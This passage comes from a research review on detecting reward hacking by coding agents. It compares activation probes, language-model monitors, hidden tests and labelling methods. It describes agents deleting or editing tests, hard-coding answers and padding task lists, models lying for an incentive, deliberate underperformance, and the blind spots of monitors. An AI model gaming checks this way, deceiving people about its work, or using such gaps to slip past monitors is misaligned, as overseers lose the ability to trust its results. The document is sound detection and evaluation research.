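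The probes could also be responding to code style, since most of HackTrace's hard-coded solutions have a comment naming the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that their probes don't need these comments. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning and penalised it whenever a word-count classifier detected cheating. The agent learned to cheat mostly without comments, and the classifier gave 339 of 344 later shortcuts a score below 0.5. A HackTrace probe that wasn't used in the training flagged 96% of them. The prompt still permitted cheating, though, so this result doesn't show whether the probe would work without that permission.

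### Taking the permission out of the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also ran the agent on their test problems with less permissive prompts, then applied six detectors without retraining them. The table gives the results for the top-eight probe, with its threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs in the main test set.

| | Read-only tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4,000 | 3,040 |
| Shortcut rate with the original prompt | 21.6% | 16.3% |
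| Shortcut rate with the new prompt | 0.9% | 19.5% |
| AUROC with the new prompt | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Shortcuts caught | 73% | 82% |
| Honest runs flagged | 0.1% | 3.0% |

All six detectors had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 in both settings. At this threshold, however, the top-eight probe's recall on shortcuts falls from 92% in the main test set to 73% (27 of 37) in the new read-only runs. The 95% interval for the 73% figure is roughly 57% to 85% from sampling error alone, and the true uncertainty is larger because all 37 shortcuts come from ten problems.

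The threshold had also become stricter in practice, flagging 0.1% of honest runs instead of 1%. A lower threshold would probably have caught more shortcuts, but a developer who tested only on invited hacks wouldn't know to lower it. Fewer than 1% of runs contained a shortcut, but more than 80% of the probe's flags were still correct.

Removing the permission changed the kind of cheating as well as its frequency. Of the 37 shortcuts, 28 special-cased the visible inputs and nine hard-coded the answers. In the full set of read-only runs, hard-coding was more common. This different mix could account for some of the drop in recall.

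The editable-test result is weak evidence about uninvited cheating because Jiang and colleagues removed only the words "by any means necessary" from the prompt. The prompt still made passing the tests the agent's only goal and allowed it to edit the test file. They conclude that the agent tampers with tests because it can edit them, whether or not the prompt includes that phrase. The clearly uninvited hacks are therefore the 37 in the read-only runs, and none of those could involve deleting a test. The experiment did not cover an agent that deletes the leap-day test after being told to leave the tests alone.

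### Kinds of cheating missing from the training data

An agent that cheats without being prompted to may choose a hack that prompted agents rarely use. To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues retrained the top-eight probe three times, leaving out one kind of cheating each time.

| Kind of cheating tested | AUROC, trained on all kinds | AUROC, trained without this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 0.996 | 0.992 |
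| Special-cased inputs | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Test tampering | 0.968 | 0.764 |

Hard-coding and special-casing both put known answers into the solution, so a probe trained on one has seen something very similar to the other. Test tampering happens in a different file and doesn't have to put any answers in the solution. A probe trained only on runs with read-only tests did slightly better on tampering, at 0.818, but still well below the 0.968 it could reach with examples of tampering.

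Transfer in the other direction depended on how the probe combined its token scores. Jiang and colleagues trained several probes only on runs with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating is tampering, and tested them on the read-only runs. The top-eight probe scored 0.959. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored only 0.671, although it had slightly outscored the top-eight probe on editable tests.

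### Hacks learned in training, and text from another model

The attention probe did better on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding it for passing the one test it could see. The prompt didn't invite cheating, but the model learned to cheat in many of the training runs. They replayed 1,894 of its cheating solutions and 2,206 honest ones through Qwen3-8B and applied the original probes.

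The attention probe scored 0.917 and the top-eight probe 0.634, although Jiang and colleagues had chosen the top-eight probe as their main one because it did best in cross-validation on the original task. A developer therefore can't rely on cross-validation on the original task to choose a probe for a new setting.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the task, prompt, author of the text and origin of the hacks all changed together. The shortcuts and the honest solutions also came mostly from differently trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, so some of the attention probe's success could come from detecting which copy wrote the code.

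In *Do prompt-elicited trajectories reflect training-time reward hacking?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly study hacks learned in training. According to Kezendirane's summary, they found that monitors trained on prompted hacks often fail on hacks that arise during reinforcement learning. But the monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on imitation transcripts did catch hacks learned in reinforcement learning, although its training data included the same three exploits.

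Training probes on another model's text may also cause problems. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that a model's activations may differ between choosing to lie and reproducing a lie someone else wrote. Jiang and colleagues cite *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2025) as a reason to question whether probes trained on other models' text will keep working as an agent changes.

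One remedy is to have the monitored model write its own examples. In *Scaling Trends*, the model writes an honest and a deceptive reply to each prompt, and a language model checks them. This produced a usable pair for about 90% of the DolusChat prompts. However, the deceptive replies are still examples of prompted deception, because a prompt asked the model to lie.

Honest examples can be just as hard to get from an untrusted model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team had to find models that were deliberately underperforming. The team couldn't be sure that the suspect models were trying their best on any task, so it trained probes on transcripts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model is weaker, so even its sincere attempts could look like underperformance. Honest examples are easier to get from coding agents, because file comparisons and hidden tests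 can confirm that a run was honest.

### Lies told for an incentive and lies told on instruction

The same question applies to deception probes, since many of them are trained on lies that models were instructed to tell. An agent that conceals that it deleted a test usually has some incentive to look successful, but no instruction to mislead anyone.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares prompted and unprompted lying in customer service. In one example, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The model first answers a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed. It then receives either a private business goal that doesn't mention lying or instructions to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The table shows how often six of the 18 models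 lied, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

| Model | Lied for an incentive | Lied on instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34% | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied most often for an incentive but ranked tenth on instructed lies. Gemma-3-12B ranked first on instructed lies and ninth on incentive-driven ones. The rankings agree better among the most honest models, since those that refused to lie on instruction also rarely lied for an incentive. A probe trained on MiniMax-M2.7 would be hard to test, because the model would supply plenty of instructed lies for training but hardly any incentive-driven lies for checking whether the probe catches them.

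Compared with models instructed to lie, models that lied for an incentive were less likely to invent a policy, leave out relevant facts or pressure the customer, and slightly more likely to misstate facts. Part of this difference may come from the prompt instructing the model to lie, which also gave it a deceptive role and worked examples.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested whether probes transfer between instructed and incentive-driven lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact, a question about it, and either an incentive to deceive or an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Probes trained on incentive-driven lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on incentive-driven ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on incentive-driven lies.

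An AUROC of 0.918 suggests that instructed and incentivised lies have a lot in common inside this model, though it is the best result from several token positions and so is probably a little optimistic. Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the type of lie. After training on instructed examples, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers in the incentive scenarios, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. The weak result on omissions is relevant here because saying "All tests pass" after a hidden deletion is an omission.

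Luikham offers two explanations for the asymmetry. Incentive-driven lies may leave subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general. The labels for these lies were also noisier, because a language model judged each answer, and this may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. If either explanation is right, a few hundred incentive-driven lies could be more useful for training than a much larger set of instructed ones, although Luikham didn't compare different amounts of data.

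### What a fair test would hold fixed

Kezendirane came close to a direct comparison, using the same agent, language-model monitor and monitor prompt on the order-matching task under two conditions. In 30 runs the agent had no encouragement to cheat, and in another 30 it was told that only the visible score counted. The monitor caught all five cheating attempts in the first group and six of the seven in the second. It also flagged 14 of the 25 runs without an attempt in the first group and 10 of 23 in the second. These results show no sign that encouragement made detection easier, but 12 attempts are too few to rule out a large difference.

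A fair comparison for coding agents would give the same model the same repositories and change only the instruction. In the leap-day example, some instructions would permit any method, some would not mention the tests, and some would forbid changing them. The instructions that don't mention the tests are necessary because an agent that deletes a test it was told not to change is also disobeying the user, and a probe might respond to the disobedience.

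The comparison between prompted and unprompted cheating should treat deletions and special cases separately. Otherwise a change in the mix of hacks, like the one in the HackTrace runs, could look like a detector's failure to transfer.

Longer transcripts give a detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a probe flags a run whenever one token scores above a threshold, and each token in an innocent run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. If the token scores are independent, the probe flags about 0.6% of innocent 600-token runs but 39% of innocent 50,000-token runs. Language-model monitors can also get worse as transcripts get longer. Kezendirane cites Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), which found that monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

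If the unprompted cheating comes from reinforcement learning, the model itself has changed, so researchers also have to check that the trained and prompted versions behave alike. Jayabahu found that a truth probe scored 0.000 on a Llama model trained to deceive and at least 0.985 on one instructed to deceive, but the instructed model also deceived less reliably. In pairs from other model families that deceived equally reliably, both versions scored 0.000, so the gap in Llama may not reflect an internal difference between learned and instructed deception.

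The probe and its threshold should stay fixed as well. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of a prompt on one model. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Retraining can therefore create differences in AUROC that have little to do with how the model represents the lie.

At the 0.9% rate in HackTrace's read-only runs, such a test would need about 11,000 runs to collect 100 uninvited hacks, and more to collect 100 of one kind. With enough uninvited hacks, researchers could train a second probe on them and compare it with the first, trained on invited hacks, using the same held-out runs. The difference in recall at equal false positive rates would show how much recall is lost by training on invited hacks.

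## What disagreements among detectors show about the labels

Suppose a probe flags the leap-day agent's run and a language-model monitor clears it. One of them may be wrong, or both may be right if the probe responds to the attempt to remove the test and the monitor responds to whether the removal changed the result. Researchers usually settle such cases by checking the label, which may also be wrong, whether a person, a model or a fixed rule assigned it.

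### Attempts and successful exploits

HackTrace's "act" label covers every attempted shortcut, while its "outcome" label covers only those that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The labels differ on failed attempts and on cases where the agent adds special cases for the visible inputs to code that would have passed the hidden tests anyway. In the read-only runs, 150 shortcuts passed the hidden tests, and nearly all were of this second kind.

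The choice of label matters most in runs where agents could edit the tests. In the test set, 2,478 of these runs contain a shortcut, but only 333 of those succeeded, so the outcome label puts about 87% of them in the same class as honest work. To see how this affects training, Jiang and colleagues trained each detector once on each label. The table shows AUROCs on the runs with editable tests.

| Detector | Trained and scored on attempts | Trained on successes, scored on attempts | Trained and scored on successes |
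|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged-activation probes | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Top-eight probe | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Probes that reread the finished files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Probe at an added question | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| File features | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.833 |

Probes trained on attempts ranked attempts at 0.962 to 0.998, while probes trained on successes ranked attempts at 0.133 to 0.650. The last column alone would make these probes look like good detectors of test manipulation.

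The success-trained detectors may be picking up signs that a run is going to pass. Many failed attempts consist of an emptied test file and no solution, which does not resemble a passing run. Jiang and colleagues trained two types of probe only to predict whether a run passes the visible tests. These probes also tended to rank attempts below honest runs, with AUROCs of 0.354 and 0.128.

The success-trained detectors might also have done worse on attempts because they had seen very little test tampering, since nearly 98% of the successful exploits in the training data came from read-only runs. Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained two detectors using only runs with editable tests, with 294 positive examples under either label, and found that the label itself caused most of the difference. A detector that reads activations from the agent's final turn scored 0.941 on attempts when trained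 on attempts and 0.435 when trained on successes. For the probe at an added question, the scores were 0.990 and 0.177.

The effect is much weaker on read-only tests, where about 80% of shortcuts succeed and the two labels mostly agree. The top-eight probe scored 0.997 there under either kind of training.

Which detector scores best can depend on the label. Across both versions of the task, the probes that reread the finished files score 0.998 on attempts, compared with 0.990 for a question probe with access to the whole conversation. On successful exploits, the question probe scores higher, at 0.990 compared with 0.969. The attempt label is better for a developer who wants to catch an agent trying to cheat, since an agent that fails at the deletion once may succeed later. The outcome label is more useful for estimating how much cheating has inflated a benchmark score.

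### Hacks among the negatives

A label can also be wrong by its own definition. To save work, Jiang and colleagues at first had GPT-5.4 label only the runs that had passed or changed the visible tests and whose solutions weren't too short. They counted all other runs as free of shortcuts.

The researchers audited the runs they had skipped and found failed attempts among them. Some agents had emptied the test file without writing a solution, which put them below the minimum length. Others had hard-coded answers on read-only tests and still failed. Judging these groups in full added 8,413 positives, so the first set of labels had missed nearly a quarter of the 34,273 shortcuts in the final data.

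Errors like these make good detectors look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 transcripts are labeled "benign", but 60 of them contain hacks that nobody noticed. That error rate of 6% matches METR's estimate for the unchecked runs in MALT. A perfect detector would flag those 60 and none of the other 940, but when scored against the labels it would appear to have a false positive rate of 6%.

For an imperfect detector, let e be the share of "benign" transcripts that are really hacks, f the detector's true false positive rate and r its recall on the hidden hacks. Then:

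apparent false positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × r

When e is 6%, a detector with 90% recall and an actual false positive rate of 1% appears to have a false positive rate of 6.3%. A detector with 20% recall and an actual rate of 4% appears to have a rate of 5.0%. The worse detector has the lower apparent rate because it misses most of the hidden hacks.

Strict thresholds make the problem worse. If a developer requires an apparent false positive rate of 1%, the perfect detector can flag only ten of the 1,000 "benign" transcripts, so its threshold has to rise until it misses 50 of the 60 hidden hacks. If the labelled hacks score similarly, the detector will catch only about one in six of those too. Its AUROC would fall much less, from 1 to 0.97, because only 6% of the comparisons used to calculate it are between two hacks.

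HackTrace is a real case similar to this example. Its first labels marked 34,612 test-set runs as having no known shortcut, but 2,004 of them turned out to contain one. Against those labels, a perfect detector of attempts would have appeared to have a false positive rate of 5.8%. Correcting the labels also raised the score of a simple detector based on 15 measurements of test edits from 0.967 to 0.988 on editable tests, so part of its apparent error had come from the labels.

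Incomplete labelling can also make a bad detector look good. In runs with read-only tests, no test can change, so the 15 measurements are useless and the detector scores 0.500, as it should. An earlier version scored 0.883 on the same runs because it had an extra feature, switched on only for runs the judge had read. It had learned which transcripts went to the judge, and Jiang and colleagues discarded it.

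### Agreement between judges

Jiang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's labels by having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 107,035 runs from earlier stages of the project under the same protocol. The two models agreed on whether the agent had taken a shortcut in 95.9% of the runs.

Two judges will often agree by luck if most runs are honest, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

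κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when the judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.90, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 58% of runs by chance. Still, two language models that follow the same instructions can make the same mistake, and kappa can't correct for that.

A person who wasn't one of the researchers then labelled 305 test-set runs without seeing the model's labels. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made each decision alone, and agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of the runs (kappa 0.94). The sample deliberately included every category, so 97.0% isn't an estimate of agreement across the whole dataset.

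The nine disagreements are more informative than the percentage:

- In two runs, the judge had wrongly reported a shortcut. The program printed the same output every time, but that output was the correct answer to every possible input.
- In five, the agent had edited the test file by making it invalid or changing expected outputs, and the annotator didn't count the edit as a shortcut.
- In two, the agent had treated one visible input as a special case, and either label was defensible.

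Only the first two are clear mistakes. The other seven depend on exactly what the definition covers, and better detectors wouldn't resolve them. Most programmers would consider changing the leap-day test's expected value from 2 to 1 an obvious hack, yet a careful annotator with written guidelines accepted some changed expected outputs.

The annotator's labels matched the final labels less often on the type of hack than on whether a hack was present. The exact category matched in 78.5% of runs. Most mismatches were between hard-coding and special-casing, or between tampering with a test and bypassing it. Results broken down by type of hack therefore use less reliable labels than the overall scores do.

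The audit also checked 30 of the 36,661 runs that a rule had labelled negative without any judge reading them, and all 30 labels were correct. With a sample that small, the rule's error rate could still be almost 10%, which would leave about 3,500 shortcuts among the runs it labelled negative.

Agreement between a detector and a label means less when both rely on the same evidence. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw a structural comparison of the old and new test files, and the file features come from the same comparison code. If that code misreads an edit, the judge and the detector may make the same mistake, and the detector will be scored as correct.

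### Four ways to check for a hack

Gabor and colleagues compared four methods on the same runs in EVILGENIE, using 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests per problem.

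The study ran three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It checked each run for hacks using hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and five language-model judges. A person reviewed 27 cases, which included every run that any of these methods flagged and solutions that passed every test but that GPT-5 classified as heuristic.

A correct program should pass both the visible and the hidden tests, an honest failure should fail some visible tests, and a hack should pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. The table totals the results for all three agents on the 145 problems with sound tests, using counts derived from the published percentages.

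| Final label | Passed everything | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution or later deletion of tests | 8 | 3 | 25 |

The middle column contains the nine runs that the hidden tests would flag. Only two were reward hacks, and four were legitimate. Each of those four failed just one hidden test, because its code was too slow for the largest test or missed an unusual case.

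The hidden tests also missed three of the five hacks. Two were hard-coded solutions that failed the visible tests, so they count as attempts but not as successful exploits. In the third, Gemini changed the testing files before running them, but its solution also passed all the original tests. Five hacks are too few to give precise error rates, but they show that hidden tests measure whether code generalises, which isn't quite the same as whether the agent cheated.

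The file check made a different kind of error. It flagged five runs in which Gemini deleted the test files after passing the tests, which Gabor and colleagues don't count as reward hacking. Gomez's stricter rule would count these deletions, raising Gemini's hacks from one in 145 to six in 145. A detector's false positive rate can therefore change with the definition of reward hacking, even if the detector stays the same.

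The judges read the problem and the final solution but not the test files, so they could recognise hard-coded answers, which the file check can't detect, but not an edited test. When the judges and the file check disagree on such a run, it is because they had access to different information. Gabor and colleagues found that the judges were highly effective on clear cases and that the hidden tests added little.

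On nine other problems, the tests were faulty. In one problem, the agent must find any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. When the input is 1, any pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs on these nine problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the others.

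GPT-5 had identified seven of the nine faulty problems in advance. The researchers noticed the other two only while reviewing individual runs by hand. A cluster of flags on one task can therefore come from a bad test or a dishonest agent.

Gabor and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this design. They spot-checked some unflagged runs but assumed that the rest were free of hacks. A hack that escaped the hidden tests, the file check and all five judges would probably have been counted as legitimate work.

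### Labels from replay and repair

A researcher who controls the environment can derive labels from what happened in it, without a judge. Kezendirane did this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* for the agent that matches orders to delivery records. Every action goes through a simulator, which keeps its own log. To label a run, a program repeats the logged actions in a fresh copy of the simulator and checks that every result and the final state match the original run.

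During the replay, the program counts either of the two known tricks as an attempt: removing a required order before dealing with it, or marking an order complete without an entry that cites that order's delivery evidence.

The program then repairs the final state by undoing one kind of manipulation, and recalculates the visible score. If the original score is higher than the repaired one, the manipulation inflated it and the attempt succeeded. For example, an agent that finishes three of six orders and removes the other three from its list has a visible score of 3/3, or 100%. Restoring the missing orders reduces it to 3/6, or 50%. An agent that tries all six orders but gets some wrong keeps its score after the repair, because it removed nothing.

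The same method would work for the leap-day agent. After the deletion, all nine remaining tests pass. If the researcher restores the deleted test and reruns the suite, only nine of ten pass. This drop from 100% to 90% measures the deletion's effect without relying on the agent's account. These labels still don't show whether the agent meant to deceive or was confused, and whether anyone can label intent at all is a separate dispute.

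In the main set of 60 runs, the program found an attempt in 14, and 12 of those attempts succeeded. It labelled 35 runs honest failures and nine honest successes. Kezendirane left out the remaining two because the agent had tried a trick that neither definition covered, and the trick had failed.

The hardest test was distinguishing the attempts from honest failures with inflated scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's AUROC on this test was 0.80, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.64 on the same inputs, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.77. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 ordinary versions while Llama completed 2. But the models differ in many other ways, and their AUROC intervals overlap, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ability.

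Switching the label from attempts to successful exploits changed little here because only two of the 14 attempts had failed. The AUROCs became 0.62 and 0.77. In HackTrace's editable-test runs, where most attempts failed, the same switch reversed the rankings.

A pair of fixed rules did better than both models, with an AUROC of 0.98. They caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. But the rules implement the same two definitions as the labels, so the two were almost certain to agree. The rules' score is a useful check on the code, but it is little evidence of how well they would detect hacks outside those definitions.

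Exact labels also helped explain the false alarms of the small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, which apparently tended to flag ordinary work in general. In a later set of runs by an even smaller agent, the monitor with its checklist prompt flagged 77 of the 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of the 113 honest successes (35%). Inflated scores, one proposed cause, can't explain these flags. Almost every honest failure had a visible score below the true progress, usually because the agent hadn't marked finished work complete.

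Giving the monitor more evidence left this problem in place. When Kezendirane added a list of how each action had changed the state of the task, Llama caught 13 of the 14 attempts in the main set, up from 10, but it also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures, up from 10.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The trick that the definitions didn't cover was padding the list of orders. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%. If it adds and completes two easy, unrelated orders, its score rises to four out of six, or 67%, without any progress on the task. Kezendirane scripted 25 such runs to replicate an earlier result from five runs, and 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders.

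| Detector | Padded runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | What the explanations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two questions, full log | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 | The extra orders, in all 25 padded runs |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full log | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | Removals of required orders that never happened |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full log and state changes | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | Removals or unsupported completions that never happened |
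| Two fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | None |

Gemini treated the padding as incomplete work, apparently without linking the extra orders to the higher score. Kezendirane suggests having a monitor recalculate the score without the suspicious action, but hasn't tested this.

Llama's explanations on the full log were wrong, even though its result looks perfect. In all 25 padded runs, the explanation cited the step where the agent changed the list but described the change as removing required orders, when the agent had actually added to the list. The flags were still useful as alarms, but a reviewer who looked for the alleged removal would have found nothing and might have dismissed the case.

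This comparison depends on having a label for padding. If the labels had covered only the two known tricks, Llama's 25 correct flags would have counted as false alarms, and Gemini would have been scored as correct for clearing 25 hacked runs. The disagreement between the models would have been the only sign that the labels were incomplete. A reviewer investigating it would have had to read the log, because Gemini's verdict and Llama's explanation were both wrong.

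### Estimating the hacks that every detector missed

Disagreements can also help estimate how many hacks remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewers confirm 80 hacks flagged by a probe and 100 flagged by a monitor, with 50 flagged by both. The detectors have found 80 + 100 − 50 = 130 different hacks. The monitor caught 50 of the probe's 80, or 62.5%. If the detectors work independently, the monitor should also have caught about 62.5% of all hacks, so the total is 100 / 0.625:

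estimated total = (80 × 100) / 50 = 160

On this estimate, 30 hacks have escaped both detectors.

Now suppose there are another 100 hacks that neither detector can recognise, such as leap-day special cases written to look like ordinary date handling. The probe still finds 80 hacks and the monitor 100, with 50 found by both. The estimate remains 160 because the formula uses only these counts, but the true total is 260, and 130 hacks remain undetected.

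Milder forms of the same problem also lower the estimate. If some hacks are easy for both detectors to find and others are hard for both, their findings overlap more than they would if the detectors were independent, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a smaller total. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors find different kinds of hacks, since a file check that finds mostly deletions will overlap very little with a probe that finds mostly special cases. Including unconfirmed flags also raises the estimate, because two detectors seldom raise the same false alarm.

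Kezendirane's scripted runs show that the method can fail badly. One set contained ten examples of the known tricks and five padded runs. Gemini and the fixed rules both caught all ten examples and none of the padded runs. The formula estimates a total of (10 × 10) / 10 = 10 hacks, which implies that the detectors missed none, but they missed five of the 15.

A random sample of the transcripts that a detector cleared avoids this weakness. A transcript with an unfamiliar hack is as likely to be sampled as one with a familiar hack, so the review can measure misses that a comparison of detectors would leave out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the layers of monitoring on the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI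 evaluates this system with audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits could measure the probes' misses if they included a random sample of the transcripts that the probes cleared.

Suppose a probe flags 600 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm 120 of the flags as hacks. They then read 500 of the 9,400 cleared transcripts and find four more. Four in 500 is 0.8%, which suggests about 75 missed hacks among the cleared transcripts. The estimated recall is:

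120 / (120 + 75) = 62%

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only four cases. A 95% interval for the number of missed hacks runs from about 20 to 190, which corresponds to recall between about 38% and 85%. Even if the reviewers had found no missed hacks, the probe could still have missed more than 50. Measuring rare misses precisely therefore requires reading many transcripts.

The reviewers also have to be better than the probe at recognising hacks. If they notice only half of the hacks they read, the sample probably contained about eight, and the estimated recall falls to 44%. A reviewer that would accept padding as harmless extra work will miss that trick, however many transcripts it reads. No sample can include runs that never reached the monitoring system. Kezendirane cites METR's recent attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring as evidence that coverage can fail.

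### How to adjudicate a disagreement

These studies suggest a procedure for when detectors disagree about a run, as in the earlier example where a probe flags the leap-day run and a monitor clears it.

1. Write down what each label means before opening the run. At a minimum, the attempt, its success and the final report need separate labels. The guidelines should also settle known borderline cases, such as deleting test files after they have passed.
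2. Compare what the two detectors received. If the monitor saw only the solution file, it had no chance of noticing a deleted test, and its verdict isn't evidence against the probe's.
3. Check the task. If the specification and the test contradict each other, or the user asked for the test's removal, the reviewer should correct the task's label before judging the agent.
4. Reconstruct the act from the files and the log. Comparing the test files reveals the deletion, and restoring the missing test and running the suite again shows whether it changed the score. Hidden tests can help with special cases, but failing one of them isn't proof of a hack.
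5. Give the run to two reviewers who don't know which detector flagged it. Each should name the action that supports the verdict, and a third person should settle any disagreement. Some runs will stay unresolved, and forcing them into a category would only add errors to the labels.
6. Record why the detectors disagreed. A detector may have missed visible evidence, or the original label may have been wrong. If the probe responded to the attempt and the monitor to its success, both may have worked correctly. Reviewers should check explanations separately from verdicts, because a correct flag can come with a false account of the run.
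7. Look for the same error elsewhere. After Jiang and colleagues found that their screen had missed emptied test files, they judged that whole group of runs. Correcting only the examples that had come to light would have left thousands of wrong labels in place.
8. Review some runs on which the detectors agree, including a random sample that both cleared. If reviewers recheck only the probe's apparent false alarms, every correction will improve the probe's score, while the hacks it missed keep their "benign" labels.
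9. Score every detector again on the corrected labels, and publish the results under the old labels too. A detector that improves only after its own flags have guided the corrections needs a further test on runs that reviewers chose without its help.
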